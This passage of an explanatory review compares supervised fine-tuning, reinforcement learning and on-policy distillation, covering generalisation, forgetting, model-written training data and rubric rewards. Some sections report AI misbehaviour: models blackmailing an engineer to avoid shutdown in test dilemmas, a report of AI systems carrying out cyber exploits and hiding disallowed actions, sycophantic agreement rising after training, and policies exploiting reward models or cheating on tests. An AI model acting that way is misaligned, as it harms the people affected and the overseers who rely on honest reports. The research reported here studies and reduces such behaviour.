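| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

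SFT made the model worse on all six tests, and PPO made it better, though PPO's gains varied widely. With new card values, the PPO-trained model gained about three points and still failed most hands. The largest gain was in new cities, but the percentages there match 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18, so that test may have been very small.

PPO also used a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. With ten rounds of checking, the score on new card values rose by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for a single round on the same computing budget.

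PPO also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied PPO directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. Starting from a model with far too much SFT also failed, because PPO couldn't restore the model's performance under the new rule.

### Whether SFT has to memorise

"Memorises" is a misleading word for what happened in the card game. A model that counts a queen as 10 in a hand it has never seen has learned a general rule, though not the one in the prompt. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so the model could learn to match the demonstrations without using that part of the prompt.

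Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to these fixed prompts. Models trained on varied instructions handled new ones. Varied prompts alone didn't prepare models for harder problems, such as five-card hands or larger boards in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but demonstrations that spelled out the reasoning helped markedly. SFT with both varied prompts and these demonstrations matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

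The amount and source of the data also matter. During reinforcement learning, a policy may produce many correct answers to the same problem, whereas an SFT dataset often contains only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amount of data in experiments with Qwen models and verifiable rewards. SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct answers as reinforcement learning, and it generalised as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of sampled answers was the same. Answers from a mixture of sources also worked far better than answers from a larger model alone. With both more answers and mixed sources, SFT generalised better than reinforcement learning. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to the data and proposes filtering to close it.

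Others change the SFT objective. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with their reweighted loss, then with reinforcement learning, and tested it on the 2025 AIME. It solved 35% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 5% after ordinary SFT. This shows that the loss affects how much a model can gain from later training, which isn't quite the same as generalising to a new kind of task.

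The studies also disagree because they test different things. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. In the navigation experiment, for example, the model already chose 80.8% of steps correctly with relative directions before the extra training, so the fall to 1.3% reflects the loss of an old ability more than a failure to gain a new one. The paper also notes that models in the card and navigation experiments were trained without long reasoning, and that those in a later maths study were trained only briefly. Brief training puts SFT at a disadvantage if models need many passes over long reasoning demonstrations, as Kopiczko and colleagues found.

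The replies make it hard to argue that SFT can only memorise. They don't show that ordinary SFT is safe, because SFT needed varied prompts, written-out reasoning or many more correct answers to catch up. These are easy to get when a model writes the solutions and a program checks them, but much harder to get from human writers, and a checker doesn't help with open-ended requests.

Developers rarely have to choose between SFT and reinforcement learning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is already strong. Some newer ways of combining the two had seemed better than running one after the other, but the survey cites work that traced part of their advantage to bugs in the training software. In that work, SFT followed by reinforcement learning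 did best once the bugs were fixed.

### What training makes a model forget

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting directly in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the answer succeeded, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

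A method can seem to forget less just because it has learned less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning and forgetting. GRPO's scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as its score on the new task rose. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting. This was worst in maths, where even small gains caused a sharp drop in the old scores.

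The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the starting model π<sub>0</sub> and the trained policy π, averaged over the new task's prompts:

$$\text{distance} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

A developer can calculate this distance without data from the old tasks. In the language models, a quadratic function of it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller experiment with images, it explained 96%, while measures of how much the model's weights had changed explained 34% to 58%.

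The small experiment also shows how training can reach the same accuracy at different distances. A network that could recognise digits and clothing trained further on digits alone, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even one. Suppose the network starts out giving "4" a 60% probability, "8" 20% and odd digits the remaining 20%. Removing the odd digits and rescaling gives 75% and 25%, which is the closest fully correct distribution to the starting point. A demonstration that always says "8" is also fully correct, but its divergence from the starting distribution is 1.61, compared with 0.22. (These two figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, which predicted forgetting almost as well.)

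Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. SFT trains the model to match its demonstrations, however far they are from what the starting model would produce.

Unlike SFT, GRPO uses the policy's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. In a concurrent study, Lai and others attributed the reduced forgetting to learning from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods.

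| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed outside dataset | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the policy and applies the SFT loss to the correct ones. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers, and keeping it low required neither training on wrong answers nor the reinforcement learning algorithm.

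SFT on suitable demonstrations can even cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. It did so in the digit experiment, where the researchers calculated the labels closest to the starting network's own predictions and used them for SFT. Nobody can calculate such labels for a language model, but a developer can get closer to them by sampling demonstrations from the model itself.

This also helps to explain the navigation result. PPO training used only compass directions too, yet it improved the model's ability to use relative ones. An update based on the policy's own answers is less likely to disturb abilities that those answers don't involve.

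The language models in these experiments had only 3 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the pattern is untested at the scale of frontier models. The experiments also used only success checks as rewards. RLHF on human preferences can also cause forgetting, known as the alignment tax. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that including the pretraining objective in RLHF substantially reduces this tax. It also notes that RLHF models can lose calibration, so their probabilities no longer match how often they are right.

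### Teaching behaviour that carries over

No one can list in advance every situation an assistant will face. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their main experiments compare SFT datasets with one another, not SFT with reinforcement learning. Models wrote the data, so the results don't concern verifiable rewards or human preferences.

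Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. For a second version, they told the model that wrote the responses to consider values such as honesty and openness, then removed those instructions before training. These responses tended to explain the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice. In a third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice.

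| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best near-copies with about 1/28 of the tokens. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. The broader check matters more because training on near-copies can improve a test score without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

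In the last step of preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, training on advice on the same topic lowered the rate of misaligned choices only from 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right works better than showing the action alone. But the rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

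They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This material was more like pretraining text than like demonstrations, and the stories were not about blackmail. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Varying the prompts during reinforcement learning helped too. Adding tool descriptions to them improved behaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

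Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that safety work needs interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

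## Human data in published training pipelines

Most of the experiments so far vary one stage of training and hold the rest fixed. Developers who release a model combine many stages. Their technical reports show which stages they used and, less often, how much of the data came from people.

These reports are weak evidence about which method gives the best output. A developer may pick a method because it is cheap, the software already exists or a licence allows it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA researchers selected one part of the training data for an open model with 550 billion parameters. They started with a public set of more than 97,000 records of web research and, without considering quality, kept the roughly 21,700 whose sources were cleared for commercial use.

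Published pipelines also largely exclude the strongest models. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models since 2024 haven't published full details of their training, and *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes one of the strongest open models, reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A published pipeline does show that its combination of methods worked well enough for the developer to release the model.

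### From human labels to model-written data

InstructGPT and Llama 2 relied on comparisons that their developers paid people to make. People also wrote most of the demonstrations at first. According to Lambert, sets of as few as 10,000 human-written examples gave state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT's release, but large model-written sets now work best on most tasks.

Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, had already made the change. Lambert, who worked on it, estimates that its SFT data contained about a million examples, mostly written by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Training continued with DPO on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. These figures are round and may be well above the true counts. Lambert likewise gives about 100,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model,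 then notes that the paper used 33,000.

DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, generated many of its own training demonstrations. Its developers began with SFT on filtered solutions from the earlier R1-Zero, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until performance stopped improving. They sampled answers from this model, kept the good ones and used about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT. Roughly three-quarters of these examples were reasoning problems. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

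*Kimi K2* (2025) describes tool-use demonstrations generated in simulated and real environments. Reinforcement learning then combined verifiable rewards with the model's grading of its own outputs against rubrics, lists of criteria for a good response. Offline DPO is still in use. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) reports one pass over 17,920 pairs, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each.

Olmo 3, a fully open model from 2025, allows the closest look at human input. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of Olmo 3's 2.1 million SFT examples. Of these, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation. These two sources alone supplied human-written prompts for nearly 15% of the examples. OpenAssistant's human-written answers account for about 0.3%, though other parts of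 the mixture may also contain some.

| Model | Stages | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | What judges the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | about 1 million | about 1 million | A language model, then automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, reinforcement learning, then both again | about 800,000 in the second SFT stage | – | Automatic checks, later also reward models |
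| Kimi K2 (2025) | SFT, reinforcement learning | – | – | Automatic checks and the model itself |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 2.1 million | 150,000 or 260,000 | A rule about who wrote them, a GPT model, automatic checks |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning, distillation from specialists | about 9 million in the categories with counts | – | Automatic checks, AI judges, a reward model |
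| Limite 1B (2026) | Distillation, DPO, then SFT and reinforcement learning in turn | – | 17,920 | – |

A dash marks a missing count, not zero. For example, NVIDIA's account of its chat reward model doesn't include the number of human comparisons, but Lambert reports that several earlier NVIDIA models used human preferences from the data company Scale AI alongside AI feedback.

Sources give two different counts for Olmo 3, possibly because they describe different versions. The larger count, from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), consists of 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 longer conversations, and 125,000 Delta Learning pairs, which were labelled without a judge by treating the larger model's answer as the better one.

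That shortcut also increased sycophantic agreement, in which a model endorses a user's view even when that view is wrong. In the 7B version of Olmo 3, the rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning, an increase that maths or coding benchmarks wouldn't reveal. Training on the unjudged pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

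The score after one training stage can also be a poor guide to the final model's quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that controlling response length during DPO lowered benchmark scores at that stage but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

### One pipeline, stage by stage

NVIDIA began Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training with SFT on almost entirely model-written data. The data included 3.7 million maths solutions from versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.5 million programming solutions from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 1.2 million chip design examples. For chat, GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt, taken from public collections of user conversations, and a reward model picked the best answer.

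NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO to every kind of task at once, generating 16 responses to each prompt. It calls this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although the tasks include chat, where a program can check little of what makes a response good.

When one model trains on many tasks at once, each task gets only a few examples per update. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, for work such as software engineering, web search and chat, each with its own data and stages. It then used on-policy distillation to combine their skills in one general model. The general model wrote responses in every field, and the specialist for that field scored them token by token. NVIDIA repeated the process once, training new specialists from the general model.

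| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Office work (GDPVal) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Avoiding made-up answers (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Olympiad maths (IMOAnswerBench) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
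| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Every stage adds data and computing, so the columns don't compare methods on equal terms. For example, the last gain in office work depended heavily on a short SFT stage that NVIDIA added just before distillation, using data similar to the specialists' own. Without that stage, distillation reached only 35.3.

RLHF has a smaller role in Ultra's pipeline than in the one NVIDIA published two months earlier in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). There, it was a separate stage near the end, meant to improve the overall quality of interaction. For Ultra, NVIDIA used it mainly to train the chat specialist. The researchers found that larger policies increasingly exploited smaller reward models, so they built the new reward model from Ultra itself. The reward model can follow written principles, so the researchers can change what it rewards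 without retraining it.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller model whose RLHF reused that reward model. A model can therefore depend on earlier human labels even if its report mentions no new ones.

### What people make instead

Automatic checks replace preference labels, but someone still has to supply each problem and its answer or tests. People had often already done this for other purposes. NVIDIA's specialist reasoning model was trained on about 14,000 problems that programming competition organisers had set over ten years, and the software data drew on bug reports from GitHub.

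Such material is scarce for difficult tasks, so developers commission more. NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. It also used professional assignments from the vendor AfterQuery, in which a model must read several files and produce a file such as a spreadsheet or report.

People also have to prevent models from cheating on automatic checks. In NVIDIA's software training, a model earned its reward when hidden tests passed, and it could have cheated by finding the human programmer's fix in the project's history. The researchers deleted all later versions of the code and blocked commands that could download them. Experts still review data on a small scale. NVIDIA's staff, for instance, read the best- and worst-scoring translations of safety examples to see whether an automatic filter was removing the right ones.

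Rubrics extend this approach to requests with no checkable answer. In reinforcement learning, an AI labeller decides which criteria a response meets, and the results add up to a reward. The table applies an invented rubric to the two Moon accounts.

| Criterion | Weight | Rocket and suits | Orbital mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that people landed on the Moon | 5 | yes | yes |
| Uses words a six-year-old would know | 5 | yes | no |
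| Explains how they got there | 3 | yes | yes |
| Mentions that they came home | 1 | no | yes |
| Uses unexplained technical terms | −2 | no | yes |

One simple rule adds the weights of all the criteria that apply and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is a criterion's weight, and *c*<sub>k</sub> is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The first account scores 13/14, or 0.93, and the second 7/14, or 0.50. The labeller can still be wrong about what a six-year-old would know, but a developer can see which criterion it misjudged.

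A single rubric also covers every response to a prompt, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs.

Language models sometimes write the rubrics instead of people. Lambert describes generating a rubric for each prompt, often starting from a general one for the field. Under one published set of instructions, a model receives a science question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. People may then contribute only the reference answer, which is far less than experts contribute when they write the criteria by hand, as Mercor's contractors did.

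Lambert considers it established that rubric rewards benefit skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) measured the gain from expert-built tasks more broadly. They applied reinforcement learning to one NVIDIA model using five sets of tasks, one at a time and with no SFT stage, and compared each result with the starting model.

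| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| AutomationBench | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Chartography | 39.4% | 50.6% |
| MultiChallenge | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% |

The model trained on business documents, without access to software tools, also gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, which tests a different kind of work. But Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells expert-made data and built four of the study's twelve main benchmarks. They compared the trained models with models given no further training, so the results can't show whether using model-written tasks, or spending the same money on preference labels, would have worked as well.

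### Learning from a teacher's scores

On-policy distillation needs no human labels during training. The student, which is the model in training, writes a response. A teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The training signal for the token at position *t* is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

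Here π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher and π<sub>θ</sub> the student. Training makes a token more likely when the signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the student begins its Moon account with "They orbited safely". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| orbited | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
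| safely | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 |

The signal marks "orbited" as the mistake, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole response one score. SFT on the teacher's own account would also give feedback on every token, but not on the student's own mistakes. Lambert relates this to a classical result on imitation. When a learner studies only an expert's examples, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length, but when the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, the growth can be linear. This is an analogy for language models, because the proof's assumptions don't hold exactly.

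The method resembles RLAIF in that a model evaluates the policy's own responses, but it needs the teacher's probabilities instead of a verdict. These probabilities can be the only training signal. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes seven specialist teachers scoring a student's responses, with the rewards from automatic checks switched off.

Based on the published settings, each distillation update appears to take less compute than a reinforcement learning update. NVIDIA used 8,192 responses per update for reinforcement learning, 16 for each of 512 prompts. For distillation it used 1,024, one per prompt, and found no benefit from sampling more. But the distillation responses could be up to 192,000 tokens long, compared with 64,000 for reinforcement learning, and the teacher models had to process them too. NVIDIA also had to train the teachers first, partly by reinforcement learning,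 so using an eighth as many responses per update doesn't necessarily reduce total compute by the same proportion.

Distillation is not always much better than SFT. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation scored 65.7% on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, compared with 65.4% for off-policy SFT and 70.2% for the teacher.

Whether a teacher shares the student's origins can matter more than the teacher's size. In *MOPD* (2026), a 30B student learned steadily from a teacher that shared its origins, but training became unstable when the teacher was a separately trained 235B model. With one version of the loss, training collapsed at around step 18, and two of the student's scores ended below 1, compared with 52 and 65 under the related teacher.

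A possible explanation from NVIDIA's researchers is that a teacher's probabilities are informative only for text it might have written itself, and the student can only be scored on what it writes. That would also explain the uneven results in NVIDIA's table. Distillation closed 88% of the gap to the specialist on software bugs, where the student could already produce most of the right steps. It closed only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the specialist had learned from solutions the student had never seen, written by a stronger outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe distillation mainly as a way to preserve behaviour and transfer it between stages. Adding new abilities may still require demonstrations.

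Developers have adopted the method quickly but use it at different stages of training. Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, published in January 2026, with the first report of the multi-teacher version, and counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) combines five specialists through distillation, after each has gone through SFT and reinforcement learning. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation comes before reinforcement learning, which includes RLHF. That model's SFT data still contain human-written material, though the amount is not stated.

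A frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from, which is one reason to train specialist models from its own. It can also give the teacher extra information. To train its coding model Composer 2.5, the software company Cursor had a model check attempts against a list of common bugs and insert a hint where it found one. Composer 2.5 with the hint then served as the teacher for Composer 2.5 without the hint.
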